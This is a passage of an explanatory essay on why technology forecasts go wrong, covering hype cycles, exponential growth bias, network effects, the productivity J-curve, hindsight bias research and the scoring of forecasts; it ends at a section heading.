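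Hype also has defenders. Building a new technology costs money long before anyone can prove that it works, and high expectations make it easier to attract investors and talented staff. The companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s ruined many of their shareholders, but other people later used the cable. On this view, nothing difficult gets built without some exaggeration. The argument has some force for things that outlast the companies that built them, like cables and railways, but much less for 3D televisions. The people who lose their savings are also seldom the ones who exaggerated.

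The charts may help bring about what they forecast. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that suppliers sometimes change their plans to suit their position on the charts, and that some big American banks spent their innovation budgets according to them. When Gartner dropped its dot for "big data", the analysis of very large collections of information, some people in that business were "mortified". If companies spend according to the charts, a technology's progress after Gartner moves its dot forward is weaker evidence of Gartner's foresight than it seems.

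### What does a trough tell you?

A technology's fall into the trough shows that people expected too much too soon, and it may mean that prices have become more reasonable. But it reveals very little about what the technology will eventually do. In 2014 Gartner placed both cloud computing and virtual reality in the trough. Cloud computing became a basic part of the world's computing, while makers of virtual reality headsets were still struggling to find buyers in 2026.

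Once Amazon had published its sales, an observer in 2015 could have told the two apart without a hype curve. Observers can judge a technology's usefulness by whether existing users keep coming back, whether costs are falling, and whether anyone can point to work they couldn't have done otherwise. Internet traffic kept doubling every year while internet shares collapsed. Cryptocurrency payments show no such underlying growth.

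Renewed excitement isn't enough to show that a technology has matured either. People may become enthusiastic again because other people have. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue that social dynamics alone can generate the entire curve, including the recovery, however mature the technology is.

The Economist's estimate gives a starting point of about a 40% chance that a technology in the trough will come back. An investor who put equal amounts into ten such technologies and lost everything on six would need the other four to return an average of two and a half times the money put into them to break even. The investor would also need to have chosen companies that survived long enough to benefit, unlike Webvan.

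## Why do early judgements go wrong in both directions?

People misjudge new technologies for several reasons that have little to do with excitement, so a calm person with accurate figures can be as wrong as someone who gets carried away. The hype cycle explains bad forecasts only by mood, with people becoming too excited and then discouraged too soon.

### How fast does doubling add up?

Suppose that 0.5% of households own a new gadget one year and 1% the next. A forecaster could continue the series in several ways:

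| Assumption | Share after five more years | After seven more years |
|---|---|---|
| The same increase every year | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Doubling every year | 32% | 128% |
| An S-curve that levels off at 100% | 25% | 57% |
| An S-curve that levels off at 10% | 8% | 9.5% |

Doubling soon gives an impossible answer, with 128% of households owning the gadget. The S-curves use the logistic function that Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn. Its growth rate is b(1 − P/K), where P is the current share, K the final share and b the growth rate at the start. This rate falls to half of b once half of the eventual owners have the gadget, and approaches zero as P approaches K. After five years, the straight-line forecast is too low for both S-curves and the doubling forecast is too high.

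Most people tend to predict exponential growth as if it followed a straight line, an error called exponential growth bias. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that in some versions of the experiment two-thirds of the guesses were less than a tenth of the right answer.

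Showing people the growth on a graph didn't help. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe a model that fits the mistakes well. People do multiply, but they typically use only about a fifth of the true exponent when they see numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they see a curve. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent for the pollution figures would multiply by 1.2 a year instead of 2.7 and guess about 400.

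How figures are presented greatly affects how well people predict exponential change. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that fell exponentially, and the best quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. It may therefore be easier to predict a falling price than the matching rise in computing power. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people about a disease that would grow from about 1,000 cases to almost a million in 30 days. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% of people guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000.

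More data can make people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers tested 128 psychology students. Those who saw three figures from a five-year period gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven figures from the same period. The extra figures made each increase look smaller. If this carries over to technology, someone who checks a product's sales every month may underestimate their growth more than someone who checks every two years.

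Teichman and Zamir also report a serious criticism of the 1975 experiment. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann pointed out that its numbers were not exactly exponential and pollution need not grow exponentially, so the participants may have had good reason to expect a slowdown. Compound interest is a better test because it has no ceiling. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers accounted for many other differences between households.

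It is often sensible to expect a new technology's growth to slow, because every S-curve eventually flattens. Exponential growth bias makes people predict too little growth while it is still fast. People who have learned to correct for this bias can make the opposite mistake and ignore the limit to growth, or assume that a brief spurt is permanent, as forecasters of internet traffic did in the 1990s.

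People can learn to make better judgements. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people thought coronavirus cases were growing linearly, and that correcting this made them more willing to support restrictions. In another experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, people predicted the next number in a series 100 times, learned the answer each time, and were very accurate. Technology forecasters usually have to wait years to learn whether they were right, and by then they may be forecasting something else.

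### When is a network worth joining?

The first person to buy a telephone has nobody to call. Suppose joining a network costs $1,000 and each other member is worth $10 to you. With 20 other members, you would pay $1,000 for $200 of value. With 100 others, you would break even. The network is worth joining only above that threshold, which is called its critical mass.

Robert Metcalfe, who later predicted the internet's collapse, sold Ethernet by arguing that customers whose small trial networks seemed useless should connect more computers. *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* (2006) reproduces a slide from about 1980 that he used to try to convince early customers.

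When a network needs critical mass, people underestimate it if they try it before their friends or colleagues have joined and conclude that nobody wants it. A company can also overestimate its network by assuming that enough people will join. AT&T began selling a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month, and predicted a million sets by 1980. It signed up only a few hundred customers. Video calls became common decades later, when people already owned phones and laptops with cameras and could join for free.

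Metcalfe's law estimates how a network's value grows with its number of users. In a network of n people, each can reach n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible connections, counting each direction separately. That is roughly n², so if every connection has the same value, ten times as many users make the network about 100 times as valuable.

*Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) quotes passages showing that the law's weak point is its assumption that all connections are equally valuable. You probably call a few people often and most people never. In *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly proposed n log n instead as the value of a network of n people. One way to get this formula is to suppose that your second most useful contact is worth half as much as your first, your third a third as much, and so on. Your contacts are then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in total,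 which grows roughly like log n, and multiplying by n people gives n log n.

Under the n log n formula, growth from 1 million users to 10 million multiplies a network's value by 10 × 7/6, or about 11.7, because the logarithm rises only from 6 to 7. Metcalfe's law multiplies it by 100. Connecting two separate networks of a million users each doubles their combined value under Metcalfe's law but raises it by only 5% under n log n. This small gain helps explain why companies have often refused to connect their networks to a rival's.

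The three critics thought the difference between the formulas could explain much of the gap between dot-com share prices and the value the internet created, according to Converge Digest (2006). That is a plausible account of how investors justified paying for growth without profits, but neither formula came from measuring what networks are worth, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap the difference explains.

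Krugman's remark that most people have nothing to say to each other is close to the point made by critics of Metcalfe's law. But he was wrong to conclude that the internet's growth would therefore slow drastically, because even if a network's total value grows only as n log n, where n is the number of members, it becomes a little more useful to each member as it grows.

### Why can the benefits take decades?

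A complement is something else that a technology needs before it pays off. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about electricity.

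Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and the share took about two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran down from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand within reach. Many of the first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

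The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But this required a new kind of factory. Manufacturers had little reason to replace old factories that were still sound, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new ones. Manufacturing productivity finally accelerated in the 1920s, and David found that the growing use of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

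An enthusiast in 1882 who expected electricity to transform factories within ten years would have been wrong. So would a sceptic in 1900 who concluded from the results so far that it never would. Delayed complements therefore lead people to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Roy Amara, who ran a Californian forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future, usually gets the credit for turning this pattern into a general saying. The saying applies only to technologies that eventually succeed. Optimists about 3D television overestimated it in both the short run and the long run.

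In *The Productivity J-Curve*, first circulated in 2018, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why official statistics can make the wait look even worse. For example, a firm's 100 workers might make 100 units a year. One year the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work and train the others, so output falls to 90. The next year all 100 work on production again and make 115 units. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity followed by a 28% rise. The fall looks too large because they don't count the valuable new methods the firm developed that year as output. They don't count those methods as an input the next year either, which makes the rise look too large. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

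Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments that went with computers and software would put the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. Total factor productivity compares output with both labour and capital. But they had to infer the size of those investments partly from share prices, since companies don't report them. If investors are overexcited, the estimate will include assets that don't exist.

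Promoters can also use the J-curve as an excuse, because a firm that is wasting its money shows the same dip in productivity as one that is reorganising successfully. We can tell them apart by looking at the firms that reorganised first. If those firms are no more productive than their competitors several years later, it is much harder to believe that the rest only need more time.

### Judging the first version

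Inventors are often wrong about what people will do with an invention. In 1878 Edison published a list of uses for his new phonograph, with dictation first and music fourth. Anyone who judged the phonograph by its usefulness for office dictation would not have foreseen the record industry.

Investors make the same mistake. Airbnb began as a website for renting air mattresses on other people's floors, and the venture capitalist Fred Wilson turned it down. He later wrote that his firm had thought too much about what the company was doing at the time and too little about what it could become. People who judge only a product's first version tend to underestimate it, since products that survive usually improve and find new uses. But Wilson drew this lesson from a company that succeeded, and an investor who always imagined a better version would also have funded many companies that never produced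 one.

*Blinded by the Hype* (Vinsel and Funk, 2022) draws on a standard theory that people adopt a technology if they think it is easy to use and will help them do something worthwhile. Researchers later expanded the theory to include what other people think of the user, and the history of Google Glass suggests they were right to.

Forecasters who ignore social acceptance usually expect too much of a technology. In the 1960s airlines took out options to buy more than 70 Concordes, supersonic airliners that could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The plane worked, but people on the ground hated sonic booms, and in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land. Concorde also burned a lot of fuel, and only 14 entered airline service. Forecasters can also underestimate what people will come to accept. Staying in a stranger's spare room sounded dangerous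 to many people in 2008, but it is now an ordinary way to take a holiday.

### Who gains from a bold forecast?

A venture capitalist can sensibly invest in a company that will probably fail. If there is a 5% chance of getting back 50 times the stake and a 95% chance of losing everything, the expected return is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 times the stake. If such investments succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail in a portfolio of 20, and less than a 1% chance in a portfolio of 100.

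In public, though, the investor has good reason to talk as if success were certain. A start-up that admitted to a 95% chance of failure would struggle to hire engineers, win customers or attract the next investor. So an investor who privately judges the odds well may still overstate them in public. A listener who believes 20 such pitches will expect 20 revolutions, when only about one is likely to happen.

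In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019), Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former professor, describes other groups besides investors that gain from hype. Consultants, whose number had grown about fivefold since 1970, win business by persuading companies that their methods are out of date. University press offices imply that products are close when the researchers know they are decades away. Journalists need readers, and Funk cites a 2018 BBC article headlined "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car".

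Public funding bodies exaggerate too. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of molecules, would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk compares this with the market for two of its most promoted materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, which was well under $5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast covered all products that used nanotechnology, but it shows how a broad definition can produce an enormous number.

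Established companies often have the opposite interest. When Ballmer dismissed the iPhone, Microsoft was selling software for rival phones. A chief executive who praises a competitor's product may alarm shareholders and encourage customers to wait for it. The press can benefit from either error, because a revolution and a fiasco both make better stories than a useful product that sells moderately well.

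But an incumbent's bias doesn't show that the newcomer will win. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School popularised the theory that cheap, inferior products often improve until they displace the leading ones. Funk argues that these improvements seldom happen. In 2015 the researchers Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven fitted every part of his theory.

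### Are investment and patents good signs?

Funk argues that the most popular figures for judging new technologies are misleading. When he wrote, US patent applications and awards had risen about sixfold since 1984, venture capital had risen about sixfold since 2001, and the number of start-ups worth over $1 billion had grown from a handful to hundreds in a decade. Yet productivity was growing slowly, and many of those start-ups were losing record amounts. Venture capital measures the money invested in a technology and valuations reflect the returns investors hope for, so neither shows that customers find the technology useful.

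Funk would rather ask who already uses a technology, what they think of it, and whether its cost and performance are improving. He compares online shopping with ride-hailing. Faster and cheaper internet connections let online shops show more pictures, so they could expand from books to clothes. Better phones made it easier to order a ride but didn't make the car, the driver or the road more productive. He concludes that ride-hailing companies could become more profitable only by raising prices or paying drivers less.

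This is a much better way to judge a technology than counting patents, but Funk also relied on losses, which can mislead in the other direction. He cited Tesla's long record of losses, but the company has reported a profit every year since 2020. In 2022 Vinsel and Funk pointed out that Uber had lost a total of $29.5 billion and suggested that most such companies might never recover their losses. Uber made its first annual operating profit the following year. Higher fares helped, as they had expected, but Uber did not become a service mainly for the rich.

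Vinsel and Funk also compared market sizes. By 2000, e-commerce was bringing in $446 billion and internet software $282 billion, in 2020 dollars. The equivalent figures for the newer technologies were $17 billion for artificial intelligence, $16 billion for virtual reality and $1.9 billion for blockchain. They concluded that people weren't buying these newer technologies in large numbers.

Sales are harder evidence than patents, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The e-commerce total must be mostly trade between businesses, since online shops took only about 1% of American retail spending in 2000. A market's size on one date also shows little about how fast it is growing, so this test is likely to underestimate technologies near the bottom of an S-curve. The test worked well for virtual reality and blockchain but quickly failed for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the article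 appeared, and that company alone now takes in far more than $17 billion a year.

Funk's critics can also reply that bold promises are useful. A manufacturer of electric cars needs charging stations, but nobody will build charging stations without electric cars. If each side waits for proof, neither invests. A confident forecast can persuade both to start together, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

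The computer chip industry did this deliberately. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed the machines and materials it would need to keep up that pace, and when it would need them. Suppliers could then spend years developing a machine with some confidence that chipmakers would be ready for it.

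Those roadmaps had dates and measurable targets, so companies could see when they were falling behind. Vague promises can also coordinate people, but may lead them all in the wrong direction. Funk thinks ride-hailing companies could have used their data to help public transport agencies plan better bus routes, with buses of different sizes and timetables that changed with the traffic. Instead, investors paid them all to compete for the same passengers in the same cars.

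## Why do past predictions look obviously right or wrong today?

People judge old forecasts knowing what happened next, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was beforehand. This hindsight bias makes Clifford Stoll's doubts about online shopping look sillier than they were in 1995, and it makes the dot-com crash look like something any sensible investor could have avoided. The old forecasts people still quote are also a small, unrepresentative sample, and some of them are fake.

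### The Gurkhas and the President

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only 12,000 men, but they were brave and were fighting in mountains that suited them. One group of students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that told each group a different outcome was the true one, so three of them had a false ending.

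| Outcome | Average estimate, ending unknown | Average estimate by students who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff got the same pattern with other students and with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Believing an outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage about the British said that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for importance, while students who didn't know the ending rated it 4.3.

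It is sometimes reasonable to raise your estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it happened. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. You draw four balls, putting each one back, and get two of each colour, so blue seems to have a 50% chance. The fifth ball is blue. If you began by treating every mix as equally likely, you should now put the chance of blue at 4/7, or about 57%, and think it was probably above 50% all along. Similarly, the internet's success is some evidence that it had good prospects in 1995, but it doesn't change what people could have known then.

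Fischhoff isolated the mistake in a second experiment by telling 80 more students how the stories ended, then asking them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending guessed what students who didn't know it had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. People who look back at Stoll's readers in 1995 are doing much the same thing.

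Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students, without warning, to recall those probabilities. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This was more common after several months (84%) than after two weeks (67%). Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events that hadn't happened, which is barely more than chance.

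The students' original forecasts were fairly good, but they had been too confident about what wouldn't happen. By their own later account, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place. The forecasts they remembered contained hardly any such surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth explain why this matters with the example of someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and remembers having said 50%. That person may decide to prepare for every 50% risk in future, and will be unprepared again when the next 30% risk occurs. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the experiment to intelligence analysts and remarks that they rarely appear very surprised by the events they are following.

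### Three different mistakes

Researchers now divide hindsight bias into three parts, which Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, sum up as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The first is misremembering an earlier judgement, as in the Nixon study. The second is believing that the outcome was inevitable, and the third is believing that you foresaw it. Someone who was unimpressed by the iPhone in 2007 might remember that correctly and still believe that its success was inevitable.

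These beliefs can move in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who had lost money on a fictitious, risky share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. One explanation is that people avoid blaming themselves by deciding they couldn't have seen the loss coming. Other people feel better if they decide that a disappointment was bound to happen. Groß and Bayen call the evidence for these motives mixed. If they are real, investors who lost their savings in 2000 may sincerely say that nobody could have foreseen the loss, while onlookers sincerely say that it should have been obvious to everyone.

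A good explanation also makes an outcome look more inevitable. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment about an imaginary battle between two armies. People who learned who had won, and also that the winners had better discipline, thought someone who didn't know the result would have expected it. People who got only an irrelevant detail, such as which way the army marched at the start, showed no bias. When the better-disciplined army lost, the bias reversed, and people thought someone who didn't know the result would have been even more likely to get it wrong. Histories of technology can create the same bias. Falling computer prices helped the internet succeed, but an account that mentions them and leaves out interactive television, which had the same advantage, will make the internet's success look easier to predict than it was.

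### How solid are the experiments?

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.60 means that the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome had no effect.

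Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). In the original, people read about scientific studies, including one that tested whether a rat would behave like a mother after an injection of a mother rat's blood. People who were told the first result were more confident that later trials would repeat it than people who were not. In the new version, with 608 people, the effect was d = 0.40, which means the average person who was told the result was more confident than about 66% of those who were not.

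A Brazilian team, Seda and colleagues (2025), also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in *Hindsight Bias*, with 431 people and a plan they had registered in advance. Their main tests found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. When they pooled all the comparisons, which was not part of the main plan, they found d = 0.12, or 55% on the same scale. The margin of error in their abstract runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is lopsided around 0.12 and may be a misprint. Both samples were much larger than Fischhoff's, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.12. The size of the bias probably depends a good deal on who takes part and how the researchers ask.

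Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found direct evidence that the bias depends on how a question is presented. Before their 90 participants learned the true outcome, they gave it an average probability of 50%. When the outcome was on the screen and the instructions told people to ignore it, the average was 59%. Immediately afterwards the same people answered again without the outcome on the screen, and the average fell to 49%, although they had just seen it. Salmen and colleagues suggest that when an experimenter displays the outcome prominently, people assume they are supposed to use it. If so, some of the bias in the laboratory comes from people doing what they think the experimenter wants. But two weeks later people tended to repeat whichever answer they had given last, so a biased answer could persist.

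Fischhoff's view has changed little. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he writes that researchers have found hindsight bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis, lawsuits and patent evaluation. The bias in patent evaluation is a direct problem for new technology. An inventor can get a patent only for something that would not have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, but the examiner has to decide this after reading how the invention works.

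Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The evidence supports a real but variable tendency to see past outcomes as more predictable than they were. "It was obvious" is therefore a poor argument, although any particular person who says it may be right.

### Founders and encyclopedias

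Most of these experiments asked people about events that meant nothing to them. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, instead studied Americans who were trying to start a business. At the time, the founders typically put their chance of success at about 80%. Cassar and Craig later asked 198 of those who had given up how likely they had originally thought success was. These founders remembered being substantially less confident than they had been.

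This mistake matters more than one about Nixon and Mao, because a founder who said 80% but after failing remembers saying 50% learns very little about their own optimism and may begin the next company just as overconfident. The study doesn't show whether founders who succeeded also misremembered, because it compared the forecasts only of people who quit. It also can't distinguish bad memory from a wish to look realistic to a researcher.

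Written histories could correct such memories or pass the bias on to new readers. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress, 2020) compared people's judgements of a state election before and after the result with versions of the Wikipedia article from the same times. Only the people showed hindsight bias. An earlier study had not found the bias in most Wikipedia articles, but had found it in articles about disasters. People who read the biased articles became more biased, even if they already knew about the disaster. In 2022 Marcel Meuer and colleagues found the bias in articles about a wider range of events, and it was stronger when the writers had more information about causes.

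People reading about a stock market crash want to know who should have seen it coming, as they do with disasters more than with elections. Histories of the dot-com years may therefore make the crash look more predictable than it was, though this is a guess based on studies of other subjects.

### Quotations too good to check

Lists of foolish predictions would mislead people even without hindsight bias, because their compilers leave out the doubters who were right. Guy Suits, the head of research at General Electric, wrote in 1951 that atomic power would be expensive for a long time. Three years later, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The chairman's prediction is famous, but hardly anyone remembers Suits's correct forecast.

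Some of the favourite quotations are also doubtful:

- Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Nobody has found any record of it. The story may come from his son, also called Thomas Watson, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had shown the plans for one new machine to 20 possible customers, hoping for five orders, and had come home with 18.
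- Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, did apparently say in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer that would run the house, switching the lights on and so on. That would make the remark much less foolish, although he gave this explanation after home computers had succeeded, when his own memory may have been unreliable.
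- Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, is supposed to have said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. The line appeared that year as a joke in the British magazine Punch. Duell himself said in 1902 that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant.

These stories probably spread because they fit what everyone now knows. A reader who thinks the success of computers was obvious easily believes that an important man failed to foresee it. Sceptics have their own list of failed predictions, such as flying cars, jetpacks and robot butlers, which leaves out the promises that came true.

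### "They doubted the internet too"

People often use such lists to defend whatever is new. *Technology Predictions* (Dixon, 2013) is a short and fairly mild example from the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Chris Dixon was a partner. Dixon quoted Stoll's Newsweek essay to show that some people had thought the internet was overhyped, then said it was easy to find similar scepticism about the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection), robotics, 3D printing and bitcoin.

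He didn't say that all four would succeed, but the comparison only makes sense if Stoll's mistake helps predict whether they will. The results so far show that it helped little. Bitcoin has risen from about $140 then to about $60,000 now, so a reader who took the hint and bought some has done extremely well. A reader who expected a 3D printer in every home, or expected to pay for groceries in bitcoin, has so far been wrong. The passage he quoted also includes Stoll's complaint that the internet was a mass of unedited data, which was one of the things Stoll got right.

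Mockery is a sign that a new technology will succeed only if people mock successes more often than failures. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new technologies succeed, and that people mock 8 of the 10 successes and 72 of the 90 failures. Of the 80 mocked technologies, 8 succeed, which is 10%, the same as the success rate for all 100. Mockery doesn't help predict success in this example, even though people mock most of the technologies that succeed.

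The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(success | mocked) = P(mocked | success) × P(success) / P(mocked).

Here it gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.1. The two 0.8s cancel because people mocked successes and failures at the same rate. The answer changes if they mocked more or fewer of the failures:

| Failures that people mocked, out of 90 | All technologies that people mocked | Chance that a mocked technology succeeds |
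|---|---|---|
| 45 | 53 | 15% |
| 72 | 80 | 10% |
| 90 | 98 | 8% |

Every row of the table has the same 8 mocked successes, and a list of foolish quotations contains only those 8. Without the number in the first column, which nobody has collected, you can't tell from the list whether mockery is a good sign, a bad sign or neither. Sceptics who say "they promised the same about 3D television" make the opposite mistake by citing only failures, since people make extravagant promises about successes too.

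A venture capitalist has a better version of the argument. If most people think an idea is silly, its shares will be cheap, so even a long shot may be worth buying. But the profit comes from the low price, and the investor still needs another reason to think the idea has a real chance. The argument also doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the technology will change daily life.

Doubters' reasons are more useful than their doubt itself. Companies were already working on some of the problems Stoll listed, so it is fair to compare a new technology with the internet only if somebody is close to solving the new technology's problems too.

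### What helps?

Fischhoff writes in his 2025 review that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. He thinks having them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help more.

Old share prices show what investors expected at the time, and nobody can revise them afterwards. In the autumn of 2001 investors valued Amazon at a little over $2 billion. If its success had been obvious, they would have bid the price up. Likewise, the high prices of March 2000 show that the crash was not obvious to most investors. Prices are more reliable than people's memories, but they are an imperfect record, since a low price may mean that investors saw a small chance of enormous success.

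Another method is to imagine a different outcome. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some participants how they would have explained the opposite result, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, also conclude that thinking about alternative explanations can help. Chen and colleagues successfully replicated Slovic and Fischhoff's evidence for the bias, but did not test this remedy. For the internet, you might imagine that most people in 2026 still shop by catalogue and get their news on paper, and spend five minutes explaining why. Perhaps card fraud never came under control, or the phone companies kept charging by the minute. If the explanation comes easily, the real outcome was less certain than it feels.

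Thinking of one or two other ways an event could have turned out is better than trying to list many. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias. Listing ten is hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the war could not have ended any other way.

The most common advice is to write forecasts down, but this works only if someone looks at them later. Fischhoff and Beyth compared the students who had made forecasts before Nixon's trips with others who only tried to imagine afterwards what they would have said. Both groups showed about the same bias, so there was little sign that making a forecast had helped students remember it accurately.

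Blank and colleagues tested a more formal version, preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions and methods before they see any results. They surveyed 351 poster presenters at conferences. Those who had preregistered their studies were no less likely to say they had expected the results. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship. The survey isn't decisive, because it measured only how expected the results felt, and scientists may preregister the studies whose results they find easiest to predict. But it suggests that a written record won't change how obvious an outcome feels.

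The record can show that the feeling is wrong. A founder can't remember 80% as 50% with the original number in front of them. A useful note has a date, a probability and the main reasons, including whatever seemed most likely to prove the forecast wrong. For the display glasses in the Google Glass case, it might read: "5 December 2026. I give a 20% chance that companies will ship 10 million self-contained display glasses in 2030. People in China are buying them, but I can't see what they would do for me that my phone doesn't." If sales then reach 15 million, the forecaster can see which of those reasons was mistaken. The forecaster should also choose the questions in advance and keep every answer, because keeping only the interesting ones would make the diary as selective as a list of quotations.

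## How accurate are technology forecasts when all of them are counted?

Few people keep a complete record of their forecasts, so researchers search old documents for every prediction specific enough to check, then find out what happened. A full count includes the dull predictions that lists of famous successes and blunders leave out. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that most arguments about whether such forecasting works rest on a few selected anecdotes.

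### How do you score a forecast?

If a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single event it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
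| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all events, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. You can't improve your expected score by exaggerating. If you believe something has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you claim to be certain it will happen, your expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

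The score partly reflects calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. Comparing scores on different questions is also unfair, because a weather forecaster may beat an expert on new social movements only because weather is easier to predict.

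Old technology forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so researchers usually have to count how many came true.

### Four attempts at a full count

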